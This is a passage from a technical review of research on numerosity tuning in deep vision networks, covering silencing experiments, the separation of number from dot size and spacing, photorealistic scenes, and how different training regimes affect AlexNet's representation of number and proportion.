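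In *Visual sense of number vs. sense of magnitude in humans and machines*, Testolin, Dolfi and colleagues (2020) gave human participants and deep networks the same comparison task, and the networks reproduced human performance. *Zero-shot counting with a dual-stream neural network model* (2024) describes a network built for counting, with separate streams modelled on two visual pathways of the primate brain. The network developed number tuning resembling that of neurons in the monkey parietal cortex.

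In *CNN models' sensitivity to numerosity concepts*, Upadhyay and Varma found distance and size effects in image classifiers and argued that this challenges the idea that infants are born with knowledge of number. These effects arise too easily to support much of a conclusion about where human number sense comes from. A more demanding comparison would check whether people and the readout misjudge the same individual images when number and ratio are held constant.

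### Responses on error trials

Nasr and colleagues reasoned that if the readout depends on the units' tuning, the tuning should be poorer when the readout makes mistakes. The units' average response to their preferred numerosity dropped to 91% on incorrect trials (p = 0.019), which fits this prediction. Nieder and Merten found a similar drop in monkey neurons.

The link between mistakes and weak responses is more informative for the monkeys than for the readout. A monkey has many other neurons that could guide its choice, so the link is evidence that the recorded cells matter. The readout receives input only from the selective units, and its weights stay fixed during testing. If it gets one pair of displays right and another pair with the same numbers wrong, the difference must come from those units' responses.

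Nasr and colleagues also silenced the monotonic units in the last three convolutional layers, and accuracy fell from 81% to 77%. They called this drop mild and said some loss was expected, because the monotonic units in the last layer were among the readout's inputs.

But those units made up only about 5% of the inputs, and the readout had learned to cope with losing a random 75%. Losing a random 5% should hardly have affected it, yet silencing these units raised its error rate from 19% to 23%. Monotonic units may carry more information about number per unit than the others. Alternatively, silencing units in the two earlier layers may have disturbed the responses of the units that remained. Silencing the same number of randomly chosen units in each layer would show how much of the increase in error comes from general disruption.

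### Silencing the units that prefer zero

Nasr and Nieder used a similar matching task with displays of 0 to 4 dots. As the readout, they trained a support vector machine on 600 pairs and tested it on another 600, repeating the procedure 50 times. It was correct in 80% of trials overall and in 96.6% of those with an empty display. If half of the trials were matches and each number was equally common, about 30% of trials would include an empty display, and accuracy on the rest would be about 73%.

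High accuracy with empty displays does not require a sense of number, because any unit that responds to light can respond differently to a blank screen and one with dots. The errors are better evidence that the readout placed zero next to one, since it wrongly matched an empty display with one dot more often than with two.

For the silencing experiment, Nasr and Nieder trained another support vector machine to classify single displays by their number of dots. They trained it on images from trials that the matching readout had got right. On other images from correct trials, its accuracy was 84.6%, compared with 20% by chance. Using only correct trials probably raised this score by leaving out displays that the units represented poorly. The selection also makes the lower accuracy on images from incorrect trials unsurprising, though Nasr and Nieder took that difference as a sign that the units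 were relevant to behaviour.

They then silenced all the units that preferred zero, a fifth of the selective units, and tested the readout without retraining it. The readout became significantly worse at recognising empty displays (p < 0.0001). Silencing the same number of randomly chosen units that preferred one to four dots did not affect recognition of empty displays, but it lowered accuracy for the other numbers. Silencing all the units that preferred a particular number from one to four also made the readout worse at recognising that number.

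The comparison with an equal number of other units makes this a good experiment, because it shows the loss was specific to zero and not a general effect of removing inputs. But the p-value mainly shows that the drop recurred across the 50 repetitions, and a small but consistent drop would give a similar value.

The experiment shows which inputs the trained readout relied on, but the remaining units may still have contained enough information to recognise an empty display. An invented example with three units shows how:

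| Unit | Response to empty display | Response to 1 dot | Response to 2 dots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefers 0 | 10 | 6 | 3 |
| Prefers 1 | 6 | 10 | 6 |
| Prefers 2 | 3 | 6 | 10 |

Suppose the readout outputs the preferred number of the unit that responds most. With all three units active, it is always correct. If the unit that prefers zero is silenced, the unit that prefers one responds most to an empty display, so the readout always outputs "one".

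But the responses of the other two units add up to 9 for an empty display and 16 for one or two dots. A new readout could learn to answer "zero" whenever the sum is below 12. Retraining the readout after silencing the units would therefore test whether the information is gone.

In an experiment closer to this test, Mistry, Menon and colleagues retrained an object classifier to report number, so the whole network could adapt. Stanford HAI's *neural networks help us understand how brain recognizes numbers* reports that removing the units that had kept their original preferred number did not affect the network's final performance.

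### Comparing selective units with other units

Nasr and colleagues did not report how well their readout would have done with units that failed the selection test, and neither did Nasr and Nieder. The 81% may therefore reflect information spread throughout the layer rather than anything specific to the selective units.

*Face detection in untrained deep neural networks* includes a control of this kind for face-selective units. The researchers trained a support vector machine to detect faces from the responses of a single unit. The classifier did much better than with shuffled responses when the unit was face-selective, but not when it was non-selective. They also compared groups of face-selective units with groups of non-selective units of the same size.

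The available evidence suggests that the number-selective units are not needed to judge number. According to Brandes and colleagues, *Trained deep neural network models of the ventral visual pathway encode numerosity* found that a readout from an object-trained network judged number better with those units excluded. A readout from the selective units alone did no better than chance on realistic pictures.

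The readout may have improved without the selective units because it had fewer weights with which to overfit its training images, so the improvement doesn't mean those units were harmful. The other units carried enough information for the task, but the readout only had to distinguish six widely spaced numbers, which is easier than telling apart the 16 numbers Brandes and colleagues used.

Truong, Noei and Karami (2024), in *Reassessing Number-Detector Units in Convolutional Neural Networks*, also found that number-selective units were not critical to how the population as a whole represented number. They used pruning, which here meant keeping only the units most relevant to behaviour. Researchers often compare a network with people or brains by checking whether the same pairs of images produce similar responses in both. This method normally gives every unit equal importance, which pruning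 avoids.

These results support an objection raised in 2020 by one of Zhang and Wu's reviewers at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference. The reviewer argued that the share of selective units matters little if the network can perceive number, because doing so might not take many units, and asked for readouts from the whole population instead.

Researchers can also silence a pattern of activity across a whole layer instead of individual units. *Learning from Natural Images Untangles Number Sense* does this with displays of black and white dots. The researchers removed the variation in activity associated with the proportion of white dots and measured how much worse a fixed readout of number became. They also removed the variation associated with number and measured how much worse a fixed readout of the proportion became. As a control, they removed as many randomly chosen directions of variation.

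The researchers also altered the responses of twelve trained networks to make the patterns for number and proportion more distinct or more alike. When the patterns were more distinct, removing one quantity from the responses did less damage to the readout of the other, but the accuracy of newly trained readouts hardly changed for either quantity. Two networks can therefore support equally accurate readouts of number even if those readouts depend to different degrees on activity related to another quantity.

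### Whether the classifier uses number to name objects

No published study appears to have silenced a classifier's number-selective units and measured how well it then classifies objects. Nasr and colleagues removed the category layer before testing the units. When Nasr and Nieder silenced units, they measured the effect only on the readout they had added.

AlexNet's category units respond to number. In *Visual number sense for real-world scenes shared by deep neural networks*, a readout used 61 of these units to estimate the number of objects in photographs. But the category scores may vary with number without helping the network classify images.

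In Nasr and colleagues' network, silencing a unit in the last convolutional layer changes a category's score by −wr/49, where r is the unit's response and w is the category layer's weight from the unit's map to that category. The division by 49 arises because the network averages the 49 units in each map before applying the weight. With a response of 2 and a weight of 0.5, the score falls by only about 0.02.

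All the units in a map share the same weight for a given category. Unlike the matching readout, the category layer therefore cannot weight a number-selective unit more heavily than a non-selective one in the same map. If number affects the choice of object name, it must do so through the averages of whole maps.

The closest published experiment concerns units selective for objects. In *Deleting object selective units in a fully-connected layer of deep convolutional networks*, Kanda, Sasaki and colleagues (2020) deleted units from two types of network. Deleting a unit that responded to only a few images slightly improved classification, while deleting units that responded to many images made it significantly worse. A unit's selectivity is evidently a poor guide to how much the network depends on it, though the selective units were of some use, since networks with both kinds of unit performed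 best.

To test directly whether the classifier uses number, the researchers would silence all 3,601 number-selective units and have the complete network classify the 50,000 photographs used to measure its accuracy. They would also need to silence an equal number of other units with similar average responses, because removing almost a tenth of a layer might lower accuracy whichever units they chose. Even if silencing the number-selective units lowered accuracy more than silencing the others, this would not prove that the classifier uses number, since the same units may respond to textures or shapes in photographs. The case would be stronger if the extra errors were concentrated in categories whose photographs usually show a particular number of items.

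## Separating number from size, spacing and object type

A readout that picks the display with more dots may be relying on a property that correlates with number. More dots usually cover more area, and they either spread over a wider region or lie closer together. Some researchers have addressed this with dot displays in which these properties vary independently of number. Others have replaced the dots with realistic objects and scenes.

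### Why no display isolates number

Suppose a display has four dots of 100 square pixels each, spread over a field of 10,000 square pixels. The field area here is the area inside the convex hull. An experimenter who wants a matching display of eight dots has several options, with all areas in square pixels:

| | 4 dots | 8 dots, same dot size and field | 8 dots, same total area and field | 8 dots, same dot size and density |
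|---|---|---|---|---|
| Area of each dot | 100 | 100 | 50 | 100 |
| Total dot area | 400 | 800 | 400 | 800 |
| Field area | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 20,000 |
| Field area per dot | 2,500 | 1,250 | 1,250 | 2,500 |

Every option changes at least two of the four properties, because of two simple equations:

total dot area = number × area of each dot

field area = number × field area per dot

If the number doubles, at least one other quantity in each equation has to change.

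The three stimulus sets of Nasr and colleagues are designed to separate number from other visual properties by fixing different properties in different displays. Each unit either passes or fails this test, so the result does not show how strongly the unit depends on each property. Another method is to let all the properties vary and measure how much each one contributes to the unit's response.

### Size and spacing as separate axes

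DeWind and three colleagues introduced such a method in 2015. Chuang, Hubbard and Austerweil (2020), in *The “Fraction Sense” Emerges from a Deep Convolutional Neural Network*, describe its two constructed quantities:

size = area of each dot × total dot area

spacing = field area × field area per dot

For the four-dot display above, size is 100 × 400 = 40,000 and spacing is 10,000 × 2,500 = 25 million. An experimenter can set each of these products independently of number. If number doubles while size and spacing stay the same, each dot shrinks to 71 square pixels and total dot area grows to 566. The field grows to 14,142 and the field area per dot shrinks to 1,768. Each of these four properties changes by a factor of √2, so none changes by as much as number does.

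The researcher then fits a unit's response r to all three quantities at once:

r = b₀ + b₁ log₂(number) + b₂ log₂(size) + b₃ log₂(spacing) + scatter

Each coefficient is the change in the response when that quantity doubles and the other two stay the same. Other visual properties correspond to fixed combinations of the three. Total area, for example, is the square root of number × size, so its logarithm is half the logarithm of number plus half the logarithm of size. A unit whose response equals the logarithm of a single property would have these coefficients:

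| Property the unit follows | Number (b₁) | Size (b₂) | Spacing (b₃) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Total dot area | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Area of each dot | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Field area | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Density | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 |
| Total perimeter | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0 |

A unit whose response is log₂ of total dot area illustrates how the regression works. Spacing is constant in this example. With four dots and a size of 40,000, total area is 400 and the response is 8.64. With eight dots and the same size, total area is 566 and the response is 9.14. With four dots and a size of 160,000, total area is 800 and the response is 9.64. Doubling the number therefore adds 0.5 to the response, and quadrupling the size adds 1, or 0.5 per doubling. The coefficients for number and size are both 0.5, which identifies total area as the property the unit follows.

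A positive coefficient for number is not enough to show that a unit responds to number, since most of the properties in the table have one. The other two coefficients must also be close to zero. Even then, the regression cannot show how the network computes its response. Density multiplied by field area equals number, so a network that computed number from these two properties would have the same coefficients as one that detected it directly.

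The same approach works for choices between two displays. Testolin and colleagues model the probability of choosing the right-hand display as

P = Φ(b₀ + b₁ log₂ R₁ + b₂ log₂ R₂ + b₃ log₂ R₃)

where R₁, R₂ and R₃ are the right-to-left ratios of number, size and spacing, b₀ allows for a preference for one side, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. They also allow for 1% of random guesses, omitted here. Suppose an observer has no side preference, a number coefficient of 3, a size coefficient of 0.6 and a spacing coefficient of zero. If the right-hand display has 10 dots, the left-hand one has 8, and size is equal, the observer is correct 83% of the time. If the display with more dots has twice the size of the other, accuracy rises to 94%. If it has half the size, accuracy falls to 64%. An observer with a size coefficient of zero would score 83% in all three cases.

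### Number, size and spacing in ImageNet classifiers

DeWind applied the method to a network trained for object recognition, which Chuang and colleagues identify as AlexNet. Some units' responses varied with number but not with size or spacing. In comparisons of two displays, the network's accuracy closely followed the curves that describe human and animal performance. The network's responses as a whole also kept the numbers in order, meaning that the pattern of activity for three dots, for example, would be more like the patterns for two and four than like the pattern for eight.

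The unit-level results are the most informative. Human-like accuracy curves arise in almost any system with a noisy signal that grows with number. Total area, field area, density and perimeter all increase with number when size and spacing are held constant, so units that followed only total area would also put the numbers in the right order. DeWind attributed the number sense to some combination of the architecture and the demands of object recognition, which leaves open how much training contributes.

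Chuang and colleagues repeated the unit analysis on VGG16, another ImageNet classifier, with 125 images covering every combination of five numbers (1 to 5), five sizes and five spacings. Like DeWind, they gave each level of number, size and spacing its own coefficient, so the analysis could also detect responses that peak in the middle of the range. For each property, they recorded R², the share of the variation in a unit's responses that the property's five levels explain. They counted a unit as number-selective if its R² was above 0.1 for number and below 0.001 for both size and spacing.

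In the first convolutional layer, 0.056% of units were selective, no more than when the researchers shuffled the number labels (p = 0.334). In the last convolutional layer, 1.53% were selective, a share that shuffled labels almost never produced (p = 0.0003). The share was larger in deeper layers than in shallow ones. This fits the idea that number selectivity builds up through the network, since a first-layer unit in VGG16 receives input from a patch only three pixels wide. The first layer still has more selective units than the last, about 1,800 compared with 1,500, because it has far more units overall.

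The cut-offs make the percentage hard to interpret. With 125 images and five levels, a unit with random responses would have an average R² of 4/124, or about 0.03, for each quantity, which is about thirty times the limit of 0.001 for size and spacing. Even if number explained half of a unit's variation and size had no effect on it, the random placement of the dots would usually raise its R² for size above the limit. The method therefore probably rejects many units that do ignore size and spacing. With small samples, the 2019 selection test has the opposite fault of accepting units that respond to size or spacing.

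Karami measured whole layers instead of single units, and compared trained and untrained versions of CORnet-Z. This network has four convolutional layers named after the visual areas V1, V2, V4 and IT. Karami used 3,200 dot images, 100 for each combination of four numbers, four dot sizes and two field areas. For every pair of combinations, Karami measured how much a layer's average responses differed, then tested whether differences in number helped explain these response differences after accounting for dot size, field area, total area and density.

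They did so only in the last layer of the untrained network, and in the last two layers of the network trained on ImageNet. Training also strengthened the relationship with number. But field area influenced the trained network's responses more than number did, and displays with large and small fields formed separate groups in every layer. So the classifier's responses to dots reflect number, but other quantities affect them more.

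Testolin and colleagues found a different balance in 144 networks that were not object classifiers but learned without labels from images of dots alone. A readout then compared pairs of displays. The researchers treated the three coefficients as a direction in space and measured its angle to the direction for each visual property. After one pass through the images, the networks' choices were 12 degrees from total perimeter and 16 degrees from number. After 200 passes, they were within 5 degrees of number.

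The judgments of forty people shown displays of the same kind were also closest to number, at 11 degrees, but only five of the forty showed no bias from size or spacing. Human judgments of number therefore also depend on other visual properties, and a good model of people should have similar biases. The networks may be close to number largely because their training images varied in little besides the number, size and spacing of dots, whereas photographs vary in many other ways.

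### Photorealistic objects and backgrounds

Apart from number, images of identical dots on a plain background vary mainly in dot size and spacing. In realistic scenes, the objects also differ from one another and the background contains edges, which makes number harder to isolate.

A network that estimated number from the total amount of edge in a picture could do well at choosing which of two pictures has more dots. Suppose each item adds 10 units of edge, and the total varies between pictures with a standard deviation of 5. Eight items then produce 40 units more than four, and the network would almost never choose the wrong picture. If varied backgrounds raised the standard deviation to 50, it would be right only 71% of the time. Differences in object type can cause even more errors. If a bicycle adds 30 units and a ball adds 10, four bicycles produce more edge than eight balls, so the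 network would systematically choose the picture with fewer objects.

A network that judges the number of objects in a scene needs to respond similarly to a bicycle and a ball, and only weakly to grass or brickwork. Researchers can check for this by training a readout on some objects and backgrounds and testing it on others. A readout that had learned only how many edges five balls produce would fail with bicycles, which have more edges.

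*Trained deep neural network models of the ventral visual pathway encode numerosity* found that number information in object-trained networks survived changes of object and scene in photorealistic pictures, while untrained networks could not distinguish the numbers. Chapalain, Thirion and Eger concluded that researchers should be cautious about using untrained networks as models of early numerical abilities.

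Their caution applies most directly to Kim and colleagues' proposal that random wiring could give newborn animals a number sense. If random wiring supports number judgments only for isolated items on a plain background, it could still explain judgments about simple displays, but it explains much less of what an animal needs outside the laboratory.

The trained networks' success is also limited, because they had to distinguish only six widely spaced numbers. When Brandes and colleagues used 16 numbers, a readout from an object-trained network did poorly, even though the objects stood against plain grey backgrounds. The two results are compatible if object training produces a coarse signal for number that carries over to new objects and scenes. Testing both networks on the same numbers would show whether the difference comes from the task or the training.

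### Number in the category units' joint activity

*Visual number sense for real-world scenes shared by deep neural networks* (2023) looked for number in the 1,000 category units at the end of a trained AlexNet. The researchers expected a picture of several objects to produce more even scores than a picture of one, because each object partly activates several categories. They divided each score by the largest one. In an invented example with four categories, one object might produce scores of 10, 2, 1 and 1, which become 1, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1, with a mean of 0.35. Three different objects might produce 6, 5, 5 and 2, with a relative mean of 0.75.

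The measured responses followed this pattern. In the mosaics of one to seven pictures, as the category units' mean response rose, their responses varied less from one mosaic to another. An untrained AlexNet did not show this combination. The trained network also showed the pattern when the researchers cut objects out of ImageNet photographs and placed them on a black background, keeping total area roughly constant across numbers.

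A flatter pattern of scores could come from more objects, or from a single blurred or unfamiliar object that weakly activates many categories. Mosaics of white noise, which contain no objects, also raised the mean response, but they made the responses more variable instead of less. Ellipses filled with noise on a black background produced both the higher mean and the lower variability. The category units therefore respond partly to the number of separate regions in a picture, whether or not the regions contain recognisable objects.

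The researchers then used photographs from MS COCO, a collection in which boxes mark the common objects in each scene. They sorted the photographs by number of boxes, from one to seven, and selected the category units whose response consistently rose (48 units) or fell (13 units) as that number increased. They trained a readout to estimate the number of objects from these 61 units, using 4,000 photographs for each number, and tested it on 150 new photographs for each.

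The estimates were too high for one and two objects and too low for six and seven. The researchers compare this to human behaviour, but any estimator that minimises its average error will give estimates closer to the middle of the range when its input is noisy. The readout's precision was modest, and three and four were the only neighbouring numbers in the new photographs to receive significantly different estimates. When used to pick the photograph with more objects, the readout did better than chance even for neighbouring numbers, and it was right 72% of the time when the numbers differed by three.

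Altering the test photographs gave some indication of what the readout relied on:

| Test pictures | Accuracy for numbers three apart |
|---|---|
| Original photographs | 72.3% |
| Objects kept, background black | 66.4% |
| Objects blacked out, background kept | Lower than for the originals, but above chance |
| Objects replaced with noise, background black | No reliable discrimination |
| Whole photograph scrambled, keeping its overall spatial frequencies | Chance |

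The objects evidently matter most, since the readout still worked without the background. The results with scrambled pictures also rule out an explanation based only on the overall amount of fine and coarse detail. The above-chance result with the objects blacked out is more ambiguous. Kitchens and streets may typically contain different numbers of marked objects, so the type of scene could be a cue to number. The readout may also have responded to the black patches, since there was one for each object.

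The category units may still have carried information about number when the objects were filled with noise, even though the readout failed on those pictures. In the earlier test with noise-filled ellipses, the units' mean response changed with number. The readout was trained on photographs, so it may have been unable to use the form the signal took in pictures of noise. Training a new readout on such pictures would show whether the information was still there.

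### Recognisable objects and human judgments

If the number signal depends on recognising objects, it should be better when AlexNet recognises them well. The 2023 study tested this by cropping each marked object and correlating the network's response to the crop with its average response to each ImageNet category. The highest correlation measured how well the object fitted a category the network had learned. For each number of objects, the researchers compared the 50 photographs whose objects fitted best with the 50 whose objects fitted worst.

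The readout was significantly more accurate on the photographs with well-fitting objects when the numbers differed by two to five. When each object received the average score of its type instead of its own score, a similar advantage appeared for differences of three or more. The advantage therefore does not come only from unusually clear pictures of particular objects, though some types of object may be larger or easier to separate from their background than others.

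People also did better with photographs whose objects AlexNet recognised well. Participants briefly saw two photographs and chose the one with more "items or something". Twelve of the 17 gave results reliable enough to analyse, and they could tell which photograph had more when the numbers differed by at least two. The trained network was more accurate than the participants overall, but well-recognised objects helped both about equally.

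The researchers also compared the pattern of human accuracy with patterns from different parts of the network. The trained category units matched the human pattern closely, and significantly better than an untrained AlexNet or the trained network's last convolutional layer did. That layer's tuning to dots is evidently not a good guide to which photographs people find easy or hard.

The human evidence is fairly weak, however, because the sample was small and the researchers did not correct the differences at individual numerical distances for multiple tests. Number is also still confounded with size and area in the photographs. Objects in a group of seven are usually smaller than objects that appear alone or in pairs, and together they often cover more of the scene. The readout could have used these properties to estimate number, since the researchers matched total area only in the pictures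 with black backgrounds.

### When training starts to matter

Training on ImageNet hardly improved AlexNet's accuracy at comparing numbers of white dots on a black background. In photorealistic scenes, however, only the trained networks could tell numbers apart.

The 2023 study supports the same conclusion but is weaker evidence for the contrast. It found that one pattern of activity was missing from the untrained network's category units, but these units could still carry information about number in another form. Testing this would require fitting a readout to the untrained network's own responses.

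Training might teach a network to respond less to backgrounds, or to respond similarly to different kinds of object. The photorealistic scenes varied both backgrounds and objects, so comparing trained and untrained networks on them does not show which effect matters more. Researchers could test the effects separately by using one set of pictures with identical dots on photographic backgrounds and another with varied objects on plain black. If untrained networks failed only on the first set, training would mainly help networks pick out items from their surroundings, whereas if they failed only on the second, it would mainly help them treat different objects as equivalent.

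Neither benefit requires the network to learn anything about number itself. A random filter responds to edges wherever they occur, while a filter trained on photographs may respond mainly to parts of objects. Summing either filter's responses over the whole picture gives a signal that rises with the number of items, but in a cluttered scene only the trained filter's signal would follow the number of objects. If this explanation is right, object training improves the input to a sum that the architecture already provides. That would explain why results are better with recognisable objects, and why number information in scenes is spread across many units instead of concentrated in those tuned to dots.

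## Changing the images and labels used in training

If object training improves number judgments only by giving a network better visual features, other kinds of training that produce good features should work about as well. Researchers can test this by training the same architecture on different images, or on the same images with different labels. Yechan Cho, Hyeonsu Lee, Emma Deneuville and Jaeson Jang report the most direct experiment of this kind in *Learning from Natural Images Untangles Number Sense*. They trained AlexNet in nine ways and measured how well each version, and the untrained network, separated number from a second quantity.

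### Displays with two quantities

The displays contain white and black dots, so the total number of dots and the proportion of white ones can vary separately. If a display has six dots of each colour, adding three more of each raises the total from 12 to 18 but keeps the proportion at 1/2, whereas the total stays at 12 if three of the original black dots are turned white, which raises the proportion to 3/4. The 18,000 displays covered all 495 combinations of white and black dots with a total between 1 and 30, in three stimulus sets that controlled dot size, total area or the extent of the group.

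The idea came from research in which Karina Hamamouche and Sara Cordes asked children aged three to nine to compare proportions. The younger children performed near chance when the proportions conflicted with the counts. For example, a picture with 3 white dots out of 6 has a larger proportion of white dots than one with 8 out of 24 (1/2 against 1/3), but anyone who relies on the count of white dots will choose the second.

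### Angle and overlap

AlexNet's last convolutional layer has 43,264 units, so each display produces a point in a space of 43,264 dimensions. Cho and colleagues kept the directions in that space along which the average responses varied most, one for number and two for proportion. Their first measure is the angle between the number direction and the closest direction in the plane formed by the two proportion directions.

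The angle matters because it affects whether a readout can separate number from the proportion of white dots. The responses can be pictured as a point on a page that moves right as dots are added. If the point moves straight up as the proportion rises, the angle is 90 degrees, and a readout can measure number by the distance to the right and ignore proportion completely.

If the angle between the arrows is 5.8 degrees, they almost coincide. Moving 10 centimetres along the proportion arrow then moves the responses 9.9 centimetres to the right, which looks like a large change in number. A readout could avoid this error by measuring only at right angles to the proportion arrow, but a 10-centimetre change in number covers 1 centimetre in that direction, and a little noise would hide it. If the angle between the arrows is 31.6 degrees, the same change covers 5.2 centimetres.

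In a space with this many dimensions, two randomly chosen directions are almost always within a degree of a right angle. The 5.8-degree angle between the directions for number and proportion therefore means that number and proportion affect largely the same units in largely the same way.

The second measure, overlap, describes how much the responses to different displays mix. Cho and colleagues fitted a bell-shaped cloud to the responses for each of the 495 combinations, using only the directions for number and proportion. They then calculated how much each pair of clouds overlapped, from 0 (completely separate) to 1 (identical), and averaged over all pairs. For two clouds of equal spread s along a single direction, with centres a distance d apart, the formula reduces to

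overlap = exp(−d² / (8s²))

If the centres are two standard deviations apart, the overlap is 0.61. At four standard deviations, it is 0.14.

### Before and after ImageNet training

Training on ImageNet increased the angle and reduced the overlap in AlexNet and in all eleven other architectures that Cho and colleagues tested. These included convolutional networks, vision transformers and the image encoder of a vision-language model.

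| Measure | AlexNet, untrained | AlexNet, trained | Eleven others, untrained | Eleven others, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Angle | 5.8° | 31.6° | 0.4–22.3° | 11.7–39.8° |
| Overlap | 0.282 | 0.083 | 0.187–0.694 | 0.073–0.181 |
| Exact number, out of 30 | 21.4% | 29.2% | 3.2–16.6% | 27.6–34.9% |
| Exact proportion, out of 7 | 69.2% | 82.9% | 15.4–62.4% | 54.6–81.2% |
| Larger proportion, conflicting white count | 49.9% | 60.6% | 37.5–61.9% | 61.3–95.0% |

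The AlexNet figures are averages over 20 networks in each state. Ten of the other architectures have only one network per state, so small changes in their figures mean little. The angle in the vision-language encoder, for example, rose only from 18.1 to 18.8 degrees.

In the exact-number task, a linear readout chose among 30 possible answers, so guessing would be right 3.3% of the time. The untrained AlexNet's readout was right 21.4% of the time and missed by 1.85 dots on average, compared with 7.48 for a readout that always gave the middle answer. Training reduced the average error to 1.27 dots.

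Several of the other architectures were near chance until trained. Readouts from the untrained EfficientNet-B0, DeiT III and PoolFormer were right 3.2–3.5% of the time. AlexNet, the source of much of the evidence for number sense in untrained networks, had the best untrained score of the twelve. But it had an advantage, because Cho and colleagues recorded from a layer that preserves positions in the image, while for most of the others they used features averaged over positions.

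A network's responses can contain information about number even when its exact-number score is low. For an untrained vision transformer, ViT-B/16, one readout gave the exact number only 5.9% of the time, but a different kind of readout picked the larger number in 96.8% of pairs. Some of the untrained networks' poor scores may therefore reflect how well the readout could learn from their responses.

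### What the conflict test measures

Training helped mainly when the number of white dots was misleading. In the conflict test, the two pictures differed by one step of proportion (1/6), and the picture with the larger proportion had fewer white dots. The readout was right on 49.9% of these pairs with the untrained AlexNet and 60.6% with the trained one. When proportion and white count agreed, accuracy rose only from 76.9% to 78.9%.

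By contrast, training made the network's judgments of number more precise in general, with no extra gain when proportion conflicted with number. For pictures that differed by a single dot, the untrained network's readout was right 57.4% of the time when proportion agreed with number and 58.4% when it conflicted. Training raised these figures to 71.3% and 68.1%.

A readout that favoured the picture with fewer dots in total would also be right on every conflict pair, without measuring proportion. In these pairs, the picture with the larger proportion of white dots has fewer white dots, so it must have fewer dots in total. Such a bias might explain why an AlexNet trained on images of pure noise scored 72.5% on the conflict pairs, better than the network trained on ImageNet, but only 52.3% when the cues agreed, a result that puzzled Cho and colleagues. The ImageNet network's improvement cannot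 come from this bias alone, because its accuracy rose on both kinds of pair.

### Wrong labels, no labels and synthetic images

Cho and colleagues changed the labels, the task and the images to find out which part of the training mattered. Each training set had 1,281,167 images, as many as ImageNet, and none came with information about number.

In the shuffled-label condition, the labels were randomly rearranged once across the photographs, so a picture of a dog might be labelled "teapot" throughout training. The network could reduce its training error only by learning these arbitrary pairings. The "developmental visual diet" condition used correct labels, but the photographs began blurred, with weak colour and contrast, and became clearer during training, roughly as an infant's vision does.

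Two conditions used photographs without category labels. SimCLR makes two altered copies of each picture by cropping, flipping, blurring and changing the colours, and trains the network to give the two copies similar codes and different pictures different codes. Rotation prediction trains the network to identify whether a picture has been turned by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees. The last four conditions applied SimCLR to synthetic images: random noise, striped gratings, "statistical" images with some of the frequency and colour statistics of photographs, and "shader" images, which are geometric patterns drawn by small computer programs.

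| Training of AlexNet | Angle | Overlap | Exact number |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.8° | 0.282 | 21.4% |
| ImageNet, correct labels | 31.6° | 0.083 | 29.2% |
| ImageNet, correct labels, developmental diet | 51.9° | 0.084 | 25.4% |
| ImageNet, shuffled labels | 1.8° | 0.565 | 4.9% |
| ImageNet, SimCLR | 46.8° | 0.065 | 21.4% |
| ImageNet, rotation prediction | 32.6° | 0.102 | 25.1% |
| Shader images, SimCLR | 58.3° | 0.052 | 20.1% |
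| Statistical images, SimCLR | 39.9° | 0.062 | 21.1% |
| Gratings, SimCLR | 35.5° | 0.211 | 18.7% |
| Noise, SimCLR | 1.6° | 0.561 | 5.9% |

Networks can evidently learn to separate number from proportion without correct category labels. SimCLR and rotation prediction both gave larger angles than ordinary category training, though rotation prediction did so by only one degree. Self-supervised versions of EfficientNet-B0, ViT-B/16 and Swin-T also separated the two quantities better than untrained versions did.

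Training on shader images gave the largest angle and the smallest overlap, so photographs are not needed either. But the synthetic images that worked best were also generally the most like ImageNet, by a standard measure of similarity between image collections. The benefit may come from some structure that shader images and photographs share, such as edges, shapes and textures at many scales.

Exposure to photographs is also not enough for a network to represent number well. The network trained on shuffled labels processed the same pictures as the ordinary classifier, yet it represented number far worse than an untrained network. Number estimates read out from it were off by 9.2 dots on average, a larger error than always giving the middle answer would produce.

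This result does not isolate the effect of exposure to pictures, because a network learns from pictures only through some training objective. Learning arbitrary labels is a particularly unhelpful objective, since two similar photographs usually need different answers. The network may have had to amplify accidental details that distinguish the photographs. Its responses fit this explanation. After scaling for overall activity, the average responses to different displays were 27% further apart than in the untrained network, but the individual responses around each average filled about 43 times the volume. The noise-trained network had the same problem.

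Useful training reduced overlap by moving the average responses further apart and reducing the spread of responses around them. In the ordinary classifier, the averages moved 50% further apart and the spread shrank by only 11%. With SimCLR on photographs, the averages moved 28% further apart and the spread shrank by 61%. The spread may have shrunk more with SimCLR because it directly rewards similar responses to altered copies of a picture.

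Cho and colleagues also shuffled only some of the labels. As the share of shuffled labels fell, the network classified photographs better, the angle grew and the overlap shrank. The results changed continuously from those of the fully shuffled network, through values near the untrained network's, to those of the ordinary classifier. So a network trained for 90 passes through ImageNet with some intermediate share of wrong labels can still separate the two quantities about as well as it did before training.

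Reducing the number of wrong labels helps numerosity tuning when labels are the only training signal. This does not show that the tuning depends on learning the categories, because fewer wrong labels also make any general visual feature easier to learn.

### Where category labels may still matter

The training conditions rank differently on exact number than on angle and overlap. The ordinary classifier scored highest on exact number, at 29.2%, followed by the developmental diet, which also used correct category labels, at 25.4%. SimCLR trained on photographs scored the same as the untrained network. Training on shaders, which ranked first on angle and overlap, gave a slightly lower exact-number score than no training.

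The two kinds of result can differ because the overlap measure uses only three directions in AlexNet's responses, while the exact-number readout could use all 43,264 units. An untrained network may carry some information about number outside those three directions, and SimCLR may discard it. Random crops could contribute to this loss, because two crops of a photograph often contain different numbers of objects and SimCLR trains the network to respond to them alike. But training on category labels also rewards ignoring number, so crops can't be the whole explanation.

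It is too early to credit the category labels, because ordinary training and SimCLR also differed in how they updated the weights, the size of the batches and how they altered the images. Rotation prediction, which used no category labels, came within 0.3 percentage points of the developmental diet. A more controlled test would further train copies of one SimCLR network, some with category labels and some without, keeping everything else the same.

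Brandes and colleagues trained the same architecture on object type, number or both. Learning both tasks lowered the F1 score for object type from 0.492 to 0.404. If recognising objects already produced most of what a network needs for number, adding the number task should have lowered the score less. The network trained only on number also had information about object type in its early layers, especially the second, but lost it in later ones. In a network of this size, the two tasks seem to compete for the later layers.

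Number is especially useless for naming the objects in their pictures, because each of the ten kinds of object appears in all 16 numbers. In ImageNet, some categories may typically appear alone and others in groups. A classifier could then use number to improve its accuracy slightly, even though the labels never mention it. Comparing classifiers trained on two sets of images with the same objects, one in which number predicts the category and one in which it does not, would show how much this matters.

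### How number improves during training

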